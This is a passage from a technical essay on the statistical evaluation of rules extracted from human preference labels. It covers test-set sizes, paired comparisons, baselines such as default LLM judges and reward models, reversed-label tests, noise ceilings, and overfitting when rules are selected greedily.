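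HH-RLHF appeared in 2022 and AlpacaEval and MT-Bench in 2023, so recent models may have seen their prompts, responses or labels in training, and no way of splitting the data can solve this. Comparing the rules with the default judge helps, because that judge is the same model without rules and has the same advantage. Reversing the labels, as Findeis and colleagues did, also helps, because a judge that repeats remembered labels will score badly. The safest test uses pairs that people labelled after the training cutoff of every model in the pipeline.

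### How many test pairs are enough

Suppose a system's true accuracy is $p$ and the test set has $n$ unrelated pairs. In about 95% of such test sets, the measured accuracy will fall within this margin of $p$:

$$\text{margin} = 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

With $p = 0.65$ and $n = 65$, the margin is $1.96\sqrt{0.2275/65} = 0.116$, or 11.6 percentage points. The table gives the margin at 65% accuracy for test set sizes that researchers have used.

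| Test pairs | Margin (points) | Where |
|---|---|---|
| 65 | ±11.6 | Findeis and colleagues, AlpacaEval |
| 128 | ±8.3 | Clifford and colleagues, AlpacaEval |
| 250 | ±5.9 | *PReMISE*, check on its regression |
| 324 | ±5.2 | Findeis and colleagues, larger AlpacaEval test |
| 400 | ±4.7 | Clifford and colleagues, Arena and PRISM |
| 1,000 | ±3.0 | Findeis and colleagues, HH-RLHF |
| 3,000 | ±1.7 | *PReMISE*, accuracy of the LLM judge |

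A score of 65% on 65 pairs is compatible with a true accuracy from 53%, little better than guessing, to 77%, higher than any system scored in Findeis and colleagues' AlpacaEval tests. Halving this 12-point margin takes four times as many pairs, and a margin of two points takes about 2,200. When Findeis and colleagues repeated their reversed-label experiment with 324 training and 324 test pairs, agreement was 61% instead of 66%. That difference is well within the uncertainty of the smaller test, so it is weak evidence of whether more training data helped or hurt.

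The formula understates the margin of error when pairs are related. If each prompt supplies $m$ pairs, and the system's successes on pairs with the same prompt have correlation $\rho$, then $n$ test pairs give only as much information as $n/(1 + (m-1)\rho)$ independent pairs. With three pairs per prompt and a correlation of 0.5, 400 pairs are equivalent to 200 independent ones, and the margin grows from 4.7 to 6.6 points. The test side of the MT-Bench split has 40 questions, regardless of how many judgements people made about them.

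A large test set can still have the wrong mix of pairs. The 20 items in *Data-Prompt Co-Evolution* included eight borderline cases because the researchers wanted a balanced but difficult test. Such a test is useful for comparing two sets of instructions, but accuracy on it doesn't estimate how often either would be right on ordinary traffic. Test sets that leave out close calls, such as Movva and colleagues' Reddit data, have too few difficult cases instead.

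### Comparing two systems on the same pairs

Two systems should predict the same test pairs, because this makes the comparison more precise at no extra cost. Each pair has only two possible answers, so whenever the systems disagree, exactly one of them is right. Where they agree, they are both right or both wrong, and the pair contributes nothing to the difference between their scores. If they disagree on a share $d$ of the pairs, the margin on the difference in accuracy is approximately:

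$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}$$

Suppose one rule set gets 260 of 400 pairs right (65%) and another gets 244 right (61%). If each had its own test set of 400 pairs, the margin of error on the difference would be 6.7 points, so the four-point lead would be weak evidence that the first is better. If they predicted the same 400 pairs and disagreed on 52, with the first right on 34 of those and the second on 18, the margin would be 3.5 points. By McNemar's test, two equally accurate rule sets would produce a split at least that uneven only about 4% of the time.

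Pairing helps less when the two systems often disagree. In Clifford and colleagues' experiments with the original extraction method, an LLM judge averaged 64.5% on test pairs and a majority vote 60.7%, and the two disagreed on about 27% of pairs. At that rate, the margin of error on 400 pairs is 5.1 points, so a single model on a single dataset could not establish a 3.8-point lead.

Clifford and colleagues averaged over 18 combinations of model and dataset, which is stronger evidence, but they give a separate interval for each average instead of one for the paired differences within combinations. Their intervals also treat the 18 results as independent, although the six models were tested on the same three datasets.

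For more complicated comparisons, *PReMISE* uses a paired bootstrap. The bootstrap draws a new test set of the same size from the original, allowing repeats, and calculates the difference between the two systems on it. After 5,000 draws, the middle 95% of the differences form the interval. *PReMISE* used this method to test a step that drops rules which too rarely favour the preferred response. The step raised accuracy by an average of 2.8 points (95% interval 2.0 to 3.6). When several pairs share a prompt, the bootstrap should draw whole prompts instead of single pairs.

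### Repeating the whole pipeline

A paired test treats each rule set as fixed, but rerunning the extraction usually produces a different one. The pipeline may draw different training pairs, the discoverer may propose different rules, and Inverse Constitutional AI picks one rule at random from each cluster.

Results can vary widely between runs. Findeis and colleagues ran their method six times on AlpacaEval pairs with reversed labels, using GPT-4o throughout. The best rule set got 47 of the 65 test pairs right (72.3%) and the worst got 35 (53.9%), with a standard deviation of 7.7 points. Someone who ran the method only once could have concluded that it works well or that it barely works.

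Findeis and colleagues describe drawing new training and test pairs for every run, but their results suggest that the test pairs stayed the same. The default judge's scores in the same experiment had a standard deviation of only 1.6 points, whereas fresh samples of 65 pairs would have produced one of about five. If the test pairs did stay the same, the 7.7-point spread across runs reflects differences between rule sets and randomness in the judge, but not the uncertainty from having only 65 test pairs. Averaging more runs reduces the uncertainty from the rule sets and the judge but does little about the uncertainty from the small test set, so a report needs both the spread across runs and a confidence interval over test pairs.

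The judge's randomness is easier to reduce. In a check on UltraFeedback, *PReMISE* repeatedly reran the judge on pairs it had got wrong, and the judge got about 60% of them right with no change to the rules. The final experiments therefore take the majority of five verdicts per pair.

### When there are too few pairs to split

Findeis and colleagues tested the rules for each synthetic dataset on the 30 pairs they came from, and likewise tested the rules for the Arena users and demographic groups on the data that produced them. Such a test can establish little, as the users' results show. For the user with 12 choices, the default judge got 10 right and the personal rule sets got 11.2 right on average. For the user with nine, the default judge averaged 8 and the personal rule sets 8.5.

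A flexible model can score much higher on its training data than on unseen data. Findeis and colleagues also fine-tuned PairRM, a small reward model, on each synthetic dataset and tested it on the same 30 pairs. It scored 100% on all three, including one on which it had scored 0% before fine-tuning. When they fine-tuned it on 65 AlpacaEval pairs with reversed labels and tested it on other pairs, it scored 38%. Overfitting probably doesn't explain the whole difference, because AlpacaEval is a harder task, but they warn that the synthetic scores likely overstate performance on unseen data.

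Cross-validation is a better option for small datasets. It divides the pairs into, for example, five parts, extracts rules from four, tests them on the fifth, and repeats this until every pair has been tested once. For a user with 12 choices, each part can be a single choice. The 12 runs would cost around $13, based on Findeis and colleagues' estimate of about $1.10 per run. The result would still be imprecise, with a margin of error of 27 points. Doing this for 100 such users would give 1,200 predictions, enough to show whether personal rule sets work in general but not whether they work for a particular person.

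Ordinary cross-validation becomes biased if the researcher tries several settings and reports the best result. Nested cross-validation prevents this by choosing the settings in a second, inner round. *PReMISE* uses it to test how well scores on individual rules predict human choices:

1. A judge model scores both responses in each of 1,000 pairs on every rule, from 0 to 10.
2. The procedure divides the pairs into five parts of 200.
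3. To predict one part, it fits a logistic regression to the score differences in the other 800. An inner round of cross-validation within those 800 pairs chooses the penalty, which limits how large the regression's weights can grow.
4. It repeats step 3 for the other four parts and averages the five accuracies.
5. A further 250 pairs from the same dataset serve as a separate check.

The inner round only prevents the choice of penalty from inflating the accuracy. The rules are already fixed when the regression starts, so if the discoverer saw the labels of these 1,000 pairs, the cross-validated accuracy will be too high. *PReMISE* extracts its rules from 1,000 pairs per dataset, but the description doesn't make clear whether they are the same pairs. The 250 extra pairs are therefore a more convincing check. They come from the same source as the rest, though, so they can only support a claim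 about new pairs from that source. A fully nested design would extract new rules in every outer round, so it would test the extraction method rather than a single set of rules.

These questions don't arise in the main accuracy test in *PReMISE*. For each of four datasets, the test uses 1,000 pairs to extract rules, 500 to check properties such as the judge's consistency, and up to 3,000 separate pairs to measure accuracy.

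### A split to copy

*Shapley-based Data Valuation for LLM Alignment via Sequential Preference Optimization* (2025), which studies how much different data sources contribute to training, provides a good template. The researchers reserved 10% of the examples only for the final evaluation and split the rest 75/25 between training and model selection. They scored every model and every repeated run on the same 512 test pairs.

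A developer with 2,000 labelled pairs could adapt this design by holding out more than 10% of them for testing, because a test set of 200 pairs would give a margin of error of 6.6 points.

1. Remove duplicates and group the pairs by prompt or conversation. If the rules are meant for new people or new models, group by person or model instead.
2. Assign whole groups at random until the test set has about 400 pairs, then put it away.
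3. Divide the remaining groups into about 1,200 training pairs and 400 validation pairs. Only then swap or shuffle the order of the responses.
4. Extract, filter and weight the rules using the training pairs alone.
5. Use the validation pairs for every other choice, including the wording of prompts, the number of rules, the voting model and the executor.
6. Fix all the settings and run the whole pipeline at least five times on different samples of the training pairs.
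7. Score every run and the default judge on the 400 test pairs. Report the average, the spread across runs and a paired interval for the gain over the default judge.

The validation set should be large enough to distinguish the options being compared. Findeis and colleagues reserved 10 of their 65 training pairs for choosing the best version of PairRM, so each pair changed validation accuracy by 10 percentage points.

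The test set can serve as a test only once. If a disappointing result leads the developer to rewrite a prompt, those 400 pairs become validation data, and the new version needs fresh pairs for its own test. A developer who expects several rounds can divide the test set in advance and use one part per round, but each result will then have a wider margin of error.

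## Choosing a score and the baselines to beat

Findeis and colleagues found that GPT-4o, applying rules extracted from 65 AlpacaEval pairs, matched 68.5% of the labels on 65 held-out pairs, averaged over six runs. That is well above guessing, but GPT-4o matched 72.6% with no rules at all. Held-out accuracy alone therefore can't show that a rule set predicts anything. It is informative only when compared with the scores of guessing, the default judge and a trained reward model on the same pairs, and with an estimate of the best score possible given inconsistent human labels.

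### Accuracy, AUC and effect size

Reconstruction accuracy is the easiest score to interpret, but it depends on how the researcher handles position and ties. If the first response, A, won 55% of the pairs, a system that always answered A would score 55%. Adding a copy of each pair with the responses swapped lowers that score to exactly 50%. Clifford and colleagues predict A when there is a tie, and with the swapped copies those predictions earn half credit on average.

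Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026, *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*) trained language models to write a separate list of weighted rules for each research question. They tested the rules on pairs of long reports that experts had compared, and counted a tie as an error. A rule set that often gives both reports the same score can therefore fall below 50% accuracy without ever favouring the wrong report.

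AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, suits a predictor that outputs a probability. It is the chance that a randomly drawn pair that A won gets a higher predicted probability for A than a randomly drawn pair that B won. Suppose a model gives A probabilities of 0.7, 0.6 and 0.4 on three pairs that A won, and 0.45 and 0.3 on two pairs that B won. Five of the six comparisons are in the right order, so the AUC is 0.83, and the accuracy is 80%. A high AUC doesn't guarantee good choices, though. If every probability dropped by 0.25, the model would predict B every time and its accuracy would fall to 40%, but the AUC would still be 0.83.

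An AUC is also usually higher than the accuracy of the same predictor, which makes it easy to misread. Let $\Delta$ be the score a predictor gives the preferred response minus the score it gives the other one, and let $\Delta'$ be the same margin on another randomly drawn pair. If swapping the responses simply reverses the margin, then:

$$\text{accuracy} = \Pr(\Delta > 0) \qquad\qquad \text{AUC} = \Pr(\Delta + \Delta' > 0)$$

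Adding two margins averages out some of the noise, so AUC is higher than accuracy. If the margins follow a normal distribution with mean-to-spread ratio $d$, accuracy is $\Phi(d)$ and AUC is $\Phi(\sqrt{2}\,d)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. An AUC of 0.672 corresponds to an accuracy of about 62%, and an AUC of 0.766 to about 70%. On Community Alignment, a reward model trained by Movva and colleagues had an AUC of 0.769 and a measured accuracy of 68.6%, compared with the 69.9% that the formula gives.

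An LLM judge that only answers A or B gets no such bonus, because its AUC equals its accuracy when the order of responses is random. A regression's AUC therefore isn't directly comparable to a judge's accuracy, even though guessing scores 50% on both.

The ratio $d$ is itself a score, the paired version of Cohen's d:

$$d = \frac{\text{mean}(\Delta)}{\text{standard deviation}(\Delta)}$$

Lv and colleagues report $d$ beside accuracy because it measures the average gap between the preferred and rejected reports' scores, relative to how much that gap varies. The two measures can give very different results. A fixed list of general rules written by people had an accuracy of 48.8%, about the same as guessing, but its $d$ of 0.192 would normally go with an accuracy of about 58%. Ties could explain the difference. For example, a rule set might score the preferred report one point higher in five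 pairs, one point lower in two, and the same in three. Its accuracy would be 50% if ties count as errors and 65% if they earn half credit, and its $d$ would be 0.38, about the same as that of the best system Lv and colleagues trained. A few very large margins in the right direction could also raise $d$ even if most of the small ones were in the wrong direction.

Annotation scaling needs a choice on every pair, so accuracy with half credit for ties is the natural main score. AUC is also useful when a developer plans to discard or relabel the uncertain pairs. Effect size is the weakest of the three on its own, because it can rise even when the number of correct choices does not.

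### The judge already knows what people like

The language model that applies a rule set has usually been trained extensively on human preferences, so it will often agree with people when asked only to pick the better of two answers. If it scores about the same when given a list of rules, the rules may be accurate, or the model may have ignored them.

A majority vote is a useful control because gaps in the rules can't be filled by a judge's own preferences. With the refined ICAI+ rules of Clifford and colleagues, it scored 64.6%, close to the judge's 65.5%. A model still has to interpret each rule before voting, so the control reduces the influence of the model's preferences but doesn't remove it.

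Findeis and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to show that rules help on AlpacaEval, because its labels probably resemble the preferences that GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo learned in training. They therefore aimed only to match the default judge there. They also ran several other predictors on both the original and the reversed labels. The figures below are percentages of 65 held-out pairs, and those for the language models are averages of six runs.

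| Predictor | Original labels | Reversed labels |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with extracted rules | 68.5 | 66.4 |
| GPT-4o, default judge | 72.6 | 26.9 |
| GPT-4o, default judge with its answers inverted | 28.0 | 72.3 |
| GPT-4o, writing its own rules for each pair | 69.1 | 30.2 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4o's extracted rules | 67.4 | 39.5 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, default judge | 64.9 | 35.9 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, default judge with its answers inverted | 33.1 | 66.7 |
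| PairRM reward model, as released | 64.6 | 35.4 |
| PairRM, fine-tuned on the 65 training pairs | 69.2 | 38.5 |

On the original labels, the three ways of using GPT-4o directly score within about four points of one another, a difference of fewer than three pairs out of 65. This difference is too small to show whether the extracted rules did slight harm or none, and there is no sign that they helped. Rules that GPT-4o invented for each pair, without seeing any labelled choice, did as well as those it extracted from people's choices.

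Findeis and colleagues suggest that a judge focused on a short list of rules may lose the more nuanced understanding it would otherwise apply. The instruction to choose at random when no rule applies may also lower accuracy, because a judge that follows it gets only about half of those pairs right, and the default judge would do better.

The same comparison matters for methods that write rules for each prompt. Lv and colleagues found that GPT-5 scored 59.9% when it compared two reports directly and 60.8% with rules it had written itself, a difference of about five pairs in a test set of roughly 570. A smaller model, Qwen3-30B, went from 54.5% judging directly to 65.7% after they trained it to write rules that reproduce the experts' choices. During that training, the much larger Qwen3-235B scored the reports against the rules. If it also did so in the test, part of the 11-point gain comes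 from the stronger judge. The matching baseline would be Qwen3-235B comparing the same reports with no rules.

### Reversing the labels

The reversed-label test separates following rules from agreeing with people. It has four steps:

1. Swap the preferred and rejected response in every pair, training and test alike.
2. Extract a new rule set from the reversed training pairs.
3. Have the judge apply the new rules to the reversed test pairs.
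4. Run the default judge on the same test pairs.

When the preference labels are reversed, the default judge's accuracy falls to about 100% minus its original score. A judge that ignored its rules would fall just as far. GPT-4o with extracted rules scored 66.4% on the reversed labels, nearly 40 points above the default judge, so the rules changed its choices substantially.

Adding the two accuracies gives a rough measure of how much the rules change a judge's answers. A judge that gave the same answers under both rule sets would be right on each pair in exactly one of the two conditions, so its accuracies would sum to 100%. Each point above 100 means the judge changed its answer on at least another 1% of the pairs. GPT-4o's accuracies sum to 135%, so the rules changed its answer on at least 35% of the pairs. GPT-3.5 Turbo's sum to only 107%, so its 67.4% accuracy on the original labels seems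 to come more from preferences it already had than from following the rules.

The five extracted rules still do worse than a much simpler method. Choosing the response that the default judge rejects scores 72.3% on the reversed labels, six points more than the rules. This is nearly the same as giving the judge a single instruction to pick the response that people would like less.

In the larger repeat, with 324 test pairs, GPT-4o scored 61.5% with rules and 33.8% as the default judge, so inverting the default judge's choices would have scored about 66%. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 54.2% with rules and 45.8% as the default judge, so inversion would also have scored 54.2%. The larger experiment confirms that rules can steer GPT-4o, but that they do so less accurately than inversion.

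There is another reason not to treat 66% as a measure of the rules' quality. Findeis and colleagues suspect that a few rules that go against the model's inclinations can trigger an "opposite persona", so that the model chooses the worse response even on pairs that no rule covers. As support, they cite a variant that keeps near-duplicate rules, which scored 70.0% on the reversed labels against 66.4% for the standard method, although repeating a rule adds no information about people's preferences. If they are right, a rule set could pass the test by getting the model to choose badly in general, without identifying any particular quality that people value.

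A fairer test uses real choices that the default judge predicts poorly. The HH-RLHF experiment, which used rules from 100 pairs to label 1,000 others, comes closer to this. Over three runs with GPT-4o mini, rules extracted from choices about helpfulness beat the default judge on held-out helpfulness pairs, and rules extracted from choices about harmlessness beat it on harmlessness pairs. This is better evidence that extraction helps than the small AlpacaEval test, because the labels were people's own and the test set was 15 times as large.

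Invented preferences are a cleaner setting because a model shouldn't know them beforehand, but they are a weaker test. On the synthetic dataset about cats, lemon ice cream and colours, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 86.7% with rules and 37.8% as the default judge. However, the rules came from the same 30 pairs used to score them. The released PairRM also scored 73.3% without any training on these pairs, apparently by luck, so baselines need measuring even on a dataset built to be neutral.

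### Against a trained reward model

A reward model shows how much of the preference signal a predictor can learn when it doesn't have to be readable by people. PairRM, the reward model in the table above, has 400 million parameters. Fine-tuning it on the AlpacaEval training pairs raised its score on the original labels from 42 to 45 correct out of 65, about the same as the extracted rules.

On the reversed labels, fine-tuning barely moved it, from 23 to 25 correct. With 324 pairs for fine-tuning and validation it improved from 37.3% to 50.0%, still well below the 61.5% of the rules. (Another table in the paper gives 37.3% and 46.6% for the small test. Those are not whole numbers of pairs out of 65, but they are exactly 121 and 151 out of 324, so they probably belong to the larger test.)

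Beating PairRM here shows that rules need few examples, not that they beat reward models in general. A sentence can redirect a large language model faster than a few hundred pairs can retrain a small network. The fine-tuning had to undo everything PairRM had learned from a much larger dataset, and reversing the released version's choices would have scored 62.7% on the larger test, slightly more than the rules. Findeis and colleagues expect that a reward model with extensive training data might surpass their method.

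Movva and colleagues provide the more demanding comparison. For each dataset, they fine-tuned a reward model from Llama 3.2 3B, a language model with three billion parameters, trying 12 combinations of settings, and compared it with a logistic regression on their 32 sparse features. The regression learns its weights only from the preference labels, so a judge's default preferences can't confound its score, and chance is the proper floor.

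Their summary figure is the share of the reference model's gain over chance that the interpretable model also achieves:

$$\text{share of signal recovered} = \frac{s_{\text{rules}} - s_{\text{chance}}}{s_{\text{reference}} - s_{\text{chance}}}$$

Here $s$ is any score with a known value for guessing, such as AUC, where that value is 0.5. The table gives the AUCs and the share relative to the reward model. The embedding column shows results for a regression on the full response embeddings.

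| Dataset | Reward model | Embeddings | 32 features | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena | 0.716 | 0.712 | 0.700 | 93% |
| PRISM | 0.722 | 0.674 | 0.671 | 77% |
| Community Alignment | 0.769 | 0.711 | 0.687 | 70% |
| Reddit | 0.833 | 0.770 | 0.717 | 65% |
| HH-RLHF | 0.789 | 0.647 | 0.587 | 30% |
| Average | 0.766 | 0.703 | 0.672 | 67% |

On average, the features achieve 67% of the reward model's gain and 84% of the gain from embeddings. The embeddings alone recover only 77% of the reward model's gain, so most of the loss against the reward model happens before any step that makes the result readable. Compressing 1,536 numbers into about four active features per pair loses comparatively little.

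Results vary widely around the average. On HH-RLHF the features are not much better than guessing, and someone reading their descriptions would miss most of what determines those choices. The missing prompt probably explains only part of this, since letting the prompt interact with the responses raised the embeddings' AUC from 0.647 to 0.674, still far below 0.789.

The share also depends on how good the reference is. The features predict Reddit slightly better than Arena, with an AUC of 0.717 against 0.700, but the share is 65% on Reddit and 93% on Arena because the reward model used as the reference did much worse on Arena. A weak reference can make an interpretable model look nearly complete. The way results are averaged has a smaller effect. Averaging the five shares gives 67%, while applying the formula to the two average AUCs gives 65%.

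Movva and colleagues compared their method with Inverse Constitutional AI by counting statistically significant rules instead of correct predictions, so none of these numbers covers that comparison. On Community Alignment, for example, seven of their features but only one of Inverse Constitutional AI's sentences stayed significant when both sets were included in the same regression. Significance is a poor substitute for accuracy in large datasets. A rule that favours the preferred response in 51.5% of 20,000 pairs is about four standard errors from chance, but is only 1.5 percentage points more accurate than guessing. Movva and colleagues don't report a direct test, in which both methods would predict the same held-out pairs.

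### The noise ceiling

Even the best possible predictor can't match every label, because people choose carelessly, disagree with each other and change their minds. If two people label the same pairs, how often they agree gives an estimate of how much of this mismatch is unavoidable.

Suppose that each pair has an underlying label, the choice people would make without error, and that each person picks it with probability $q$. Two people agree when both are right or both are wrong. If they agree 66% of the time, then:

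$$q^2 + (1-q)^2 = 0.66 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad q = \frac{1+\sqrt{2(0.66)-1}}{2} \approx 0.78$$

A system that always predicted the underlying label would therefore match one person's recorded choices about 78% of the time. This ceiling is higher than the rate at which two people agree, because errors by either person can lower agreement.

The calculation assumes that an underlying label exists for every pair, that everyone has the same chance of error on every pair, and that the errors are independent. The equal error rate is the least plausible assumption. Consider the opposite extreme, in which everyone agrees on 32% of the pairs and tosses a coin on the rest. Two people would again agree 66% of the time (32% plus half of 68%), but no predictor could beat 66%, since nothing predicts a coin. For any agreement rate $a$ between two people, the ceiling for predicting one person's choices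 lies between these cases:

$$a \;\le\; \text{ceiling} \;\le\; \frac{1+\sqrt{2a-1}}{2}$$

Real data fall somewhere in between. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) compared one withheld annotator's judgement with the other annotators' grades in HelpSteer3, a dataset in which annotators grade how strongly they prefer a response. The withheld judgement agreed with the others 3.65 points more often (95% interval 2.98 to 4.32) where their preferences were strong than where they were weak. Error rates vary between pairs, so the true ceiling is below the upper figure.

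The people who labelled the AlpacaFarm data tended to prefer longer answers. A shared bias like this would be an error if the target were quality, but it is part of the signal if the target is what people will choose, so a good rule set should include it.

Many datasets use majority votes as labels, which raises the ceiling because one careless vote no longer decides a pair. *AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023), which Findeis and colleagues cite as the source of their AlpacaEval pairs, reports that one person agreed with the majority of three others 66% of the time. The formula above doesn't apply to this figure because it compares two single people. Under the same assumptions, a person who agrees with a majority of three 66% of the time is right 74% of the time, and the majority is right 83% of the time. With four votes and random tie-breaking, as in the labels that Findeis and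 colleagues used, the label is also right 83% of the time.

| Test pairs | Measured agreement | Ceiling on the labels used |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval | 66%, one person with a majority of three | 66% to 83% |
| Research reports of Lv and colleagues | 71.4%, between two experts | 71% to 92% |
| Arena and PRISM | none, because the person who wrote the prompt also chose | unknown |

Lv and colleagues treat their 71.4% as a practical upper bound and conclude that a system with 65.7% accuracy has closed most of the gap. But their labels are majority votes of at least three experts, and 71.4% is the lowest possible ceiling for such labels. Their system is 73% of the way from chance to a ceiling of 71.4%, but only 37% of the way to a ceiling of 92%. Disagreement among experts may therefore explain most of the remaining errors or relatively few of them.

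AlpacaFarm also shows that a model can score above a person. GPT-4 with one prompt agreed with the majority 68% of the time, compared with 66% for a held-out person. GPT-4 departed from the majority of its own repeated answers only about 10% of the time, against 35% for people, so random errors lower its score less. Ordinary users may agree with the majority less than 66% of the time, because Dubois and colleagues kept only the 16 of 34 crowdworkers who agreed with the researchers' judgements more than 70% of the time.

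Some published ceilings are too high because they include a rater's own vote in the majority used to score that rater. *TASTE* (2026), a dataset of designers' preferences between AI-generated graphics, has five raters per pair. It reports a ceiling of 74.1%, meant as the accuracy of one rater against the majority of the other four, but calculates it as the share of all five raters who chose the more popular graphic. Five raters choosing by coin toss would average 69% on this formula.

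Comparing separate groups of people avoids the problem. *The Limits of Reference-Free Speech Quality Metrics as Evaluators and Rewards* (2026) did this for listeners who compared synthetic voices. Among pairs of clips from commercial systems with a clear majority preference, individual listeners agreed with the majority 76.4% of the time. But when the researchers randomly split the 15 listeners for each pair into halves, the two halves chose the same clip only 53% of the time. The 76.4% figure alone would have made these preferences look predictable, when they were barely predictable at all. On an older dataset with more audible flaws, the halves agreed 81% of the time.

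*Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026) applies the same principle to the labels used for scoring, estimating the ceiling from one half of the annotators and scoring the classifier on the other half. If a classifier still beats the ceiling by more than the uncertainty allows, the paper treats this as a sign of leaked test labels, mismatched methods or a ceiling set too low, never as superhuman performance.

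When a dataset has only one label per pair, as Arena and PRISM do, a reward model's accuracy has to stand in for the ceiling. Movva and colleagues call their reward model an oracle, but its accuracy is only a lower bound on how much is predictable. On Community Alignment, their eight-billion-parameter model was 68.7% accurate and the smaller one 68.6%, which suggests that a larger network of the same kind would add little.

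Collecting a second label is often affordable if it is done only for the test set. If another person judged 400 test pairs and agreed with the recorded label 66% of the time, that rate would be uncertain by about 4.6 points either way, which would put the upper estimate of the ceiling between 74% and 82%. For Arena, the second person would be judging answers to someone else's prompts, so some disagreement would come from not knowing what the original user wanted.

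## Comparing training and test accuracy

On average, a majority vote over 30 extracted rules matched 69.5% of the choices the rules came from but only 60.7% of new choices from the same datasets, so its lead over guessing fell by nearly half. Clifford and colleagues measured this drop for five executors, which are different ways of combining the rules. This helps to separate the part of the drop that comes from the rules from the part that comes from how they are combined.

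### Five executors, one pool of rules

Clifford and colleagues ran Inverse Constitutional AI on AlpacaEval, Arena and PRISM with six language models: GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-5.4 mini, GPT-5.4 nano, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek v3.1. In each of the 18 combinations of dataset and model, the same model did all the language tasks.

1. As the discoverer, it proposed 400 candidate rules from the training pairs. Clustering reduced them to 100.
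2. As the voting model, it applied the 100 rules to every training pair.
3. Greedy selection, which adds one rule at a time to raise the majority vote's training accuracy, then cut the 100 to 30.
4. Each executor predicted the choices on the training pairs and on the test pairs. AlpacaEval supplied 520 training and 128 test pairs, and Arena and PRISM each supplied 800 and 400.

The LLM judge, the majority vote and the priority vote are familiar executors. The other two learn from the training votes how to combine the rules. A decision tree is a flowchart of questions such as "did rule 7 favour response A?", and each path ends in a prediction. Boosted trees add up the outputs of many small trees, each of which corrects errors left by the earlier ones.

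The executors differ in how much they take from the training labels, and the table lists this next to their average accuracy.

| Executor | What it takes from the training labels | Training (%) | Test (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM judge | the list of rules | 66.4 | 64.5 | 1.9 |
| Majority vote | a list chosen to maximise this very vote | 69.5 | 60.7 | 8.8 |
| Priority vote | the list and the order of the rules | 65.2 | 60.1 | 5.1 |
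| Boosted trees | which votes to combine, and with what weights | 68.8 | 61.3 | 7.5 |
| Decision tree | which questions to ask, and in what order | 63.2 | 58.0 | 5.2 |

Every executor was less accurate on the test pairs than in training, and the majority vote's accuracy fell the most. It ranked first of the five in training but third on the test, so choosing an executor by training accuracy would have meant choosing one that scored 3.8 points below the LLM judge on the test pairs.

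The averages in the table have 95% intervals of ±1.6 to ±3.0 points, which makes the gaps between training and test accuracy look less certain than they are. Calculating the gap for each combination of model and dataset from the published results, and then averaging, gives a more precise estimate. The majority vote's average gap is 8.8 points (±1.1), ranging across the 18 combinations from 4.4 (GPT-4o on AlpacaEval) to 13.3 (GPT-4o mini on Arena). The LLM judge's average gap is 1.9 points (±1.2), and in three combinations the judge did better on the test pairs. These intervals are somewhat too narrow because the six models shared the same three datasets.

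The decision tree has a smaller gap between training and test accuracy than the majority vote, but its test accuracy is the lowest of the five. In the worst case, GPT-4o mini's tree on AlpacaEval scored 62.9% in training and 46.9% on the test, which is worse than random guessing. The averages also hide some rule sets that predict almost nothing. GPT-5.4 nano's majority vote on Arena scored 60.5% in training and 52.7% on 400 test pairs, which is within the margin of error of 50%.

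### How selection rewards luck

Most of the majority vote's gap probably comes from choosing the best-looking rules out of many. Suppose a discoverer proposes 400 rules that have nothing to do with anyone's preferences. Each applies to four training pairs and votes at random on them. The chance that such a rule is right all four times is

$$\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^4 = \tfrac{1}{16}$$

so on average 400/16 = 25 of the rules will have a perfect record. A procedure that keeps the 30 most accurate rules will keep those 25 and fill the last five places with rules that were right three times out of four. The 30 rules will average 96% in training. On new pairs they will average 50%.

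The chance that a useless rule does well by luck falls quickly as the rule applies to more pairs. The table shows how many of the 400 useless rules would be right on at least 75% of the training pairs they apply to.

| Training pairs each rule applies to | Useless rules, out of 400, that look at least 75% accurate |
|---|---|
| 4 | 125 |
| 8 | 58 |
| 20 | 8 |
| 40 | fewer than 1 |

Real candidates have a further advantage over these random ones. The discoverer wrote each rule to explain a particular labelled pair in the training set, so the rule will nearly always be right about that pair. If it applies to no other pair, it will nearly always score 100%. If all 400 useless rules are right about their original pairs, each has to be right by chance on only three others, and about 50 will have a perfect record.

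The rules that DeepSeek v3.1 extracted from AlpacaEval closely resemble this example. The 30 chosen rules had a median coverage of 0.4%, or two of the 520 training pairs. Their median training accuracy was 100% and the mean was 88.0%. On the test pairs, mean accuracy fell to 59.4%. Median coverage on the test pairs was zero, so more than half of the chosen rules applied to none of the 128 pairs, and the 59.4% is presumably the mean for the rest. Coverage was this low even though the voting prompt allowed a rule to be marked as not applicable only if it "truly cannot apply" to either text.

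If all 100 rules that DeepSeek voted on had been useless and had applied to two pairs each, about 25 would have had a perfect record by chance. In fact, a few broad rules raised the mean coverage to 7.0%, and the average accuracy of 59.4% on new pairs suggests that some of the rules had real predictive value.

Rules this narrow can raise a majority vote's training accuracy by breaking ties when the broad rules split evenly on a pair. If 20 narrow rules each corrected two wrong predictions, the majority vote would gain 40 pairs out of 520, or 7.7 points, but would keep almost none of that gain on new pairs. This is an upper estimate, but it is close to the drop in DeepSeek's majority vote accuracy on AlpacaEval, from 70.0% to 61.7%.

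The greedy procedure probably also favours narrow rules because it keeps adding rules until it has 30, even when no remaining candidate helps. At that point, a broad but mediocre rule would spoil some correct predictions, whereas a rule that applies to two pairs can spoil at most two. Findeis and colleagues guard against narrow rules with a 10% coverage threshold. On 520 pairs, a rule must then apply to at least 52, which makes it very unlikely to reach 75% accuracy by chance. The median coverage of DeepSeek's chosen rules shows that the greedy selection applied no such threshold.

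Selection luck doesn't fully explain the drop in accuracy from training to test. On Arena, DeepSeek's chosen rules were much broader, with a median coverage of 21.5%, or about 170 of the 800 training pairs, yet their mean accuracy still fell from 70.0% to 58.5%. Picking the best 30 of 100 useless rules with that coverage would inflate their accuracy by only about four points. Arena's test pairs may also have been harder than its training pairs, since the LLM judge did worse on them with all six models, by three points on average. Together, these two causes still leave part of the drop unexplained. The published figures for individual rules are hard to use for the other five models, because the training and test results seem to list those models in different orders.

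### Choosing rules together or one at a time

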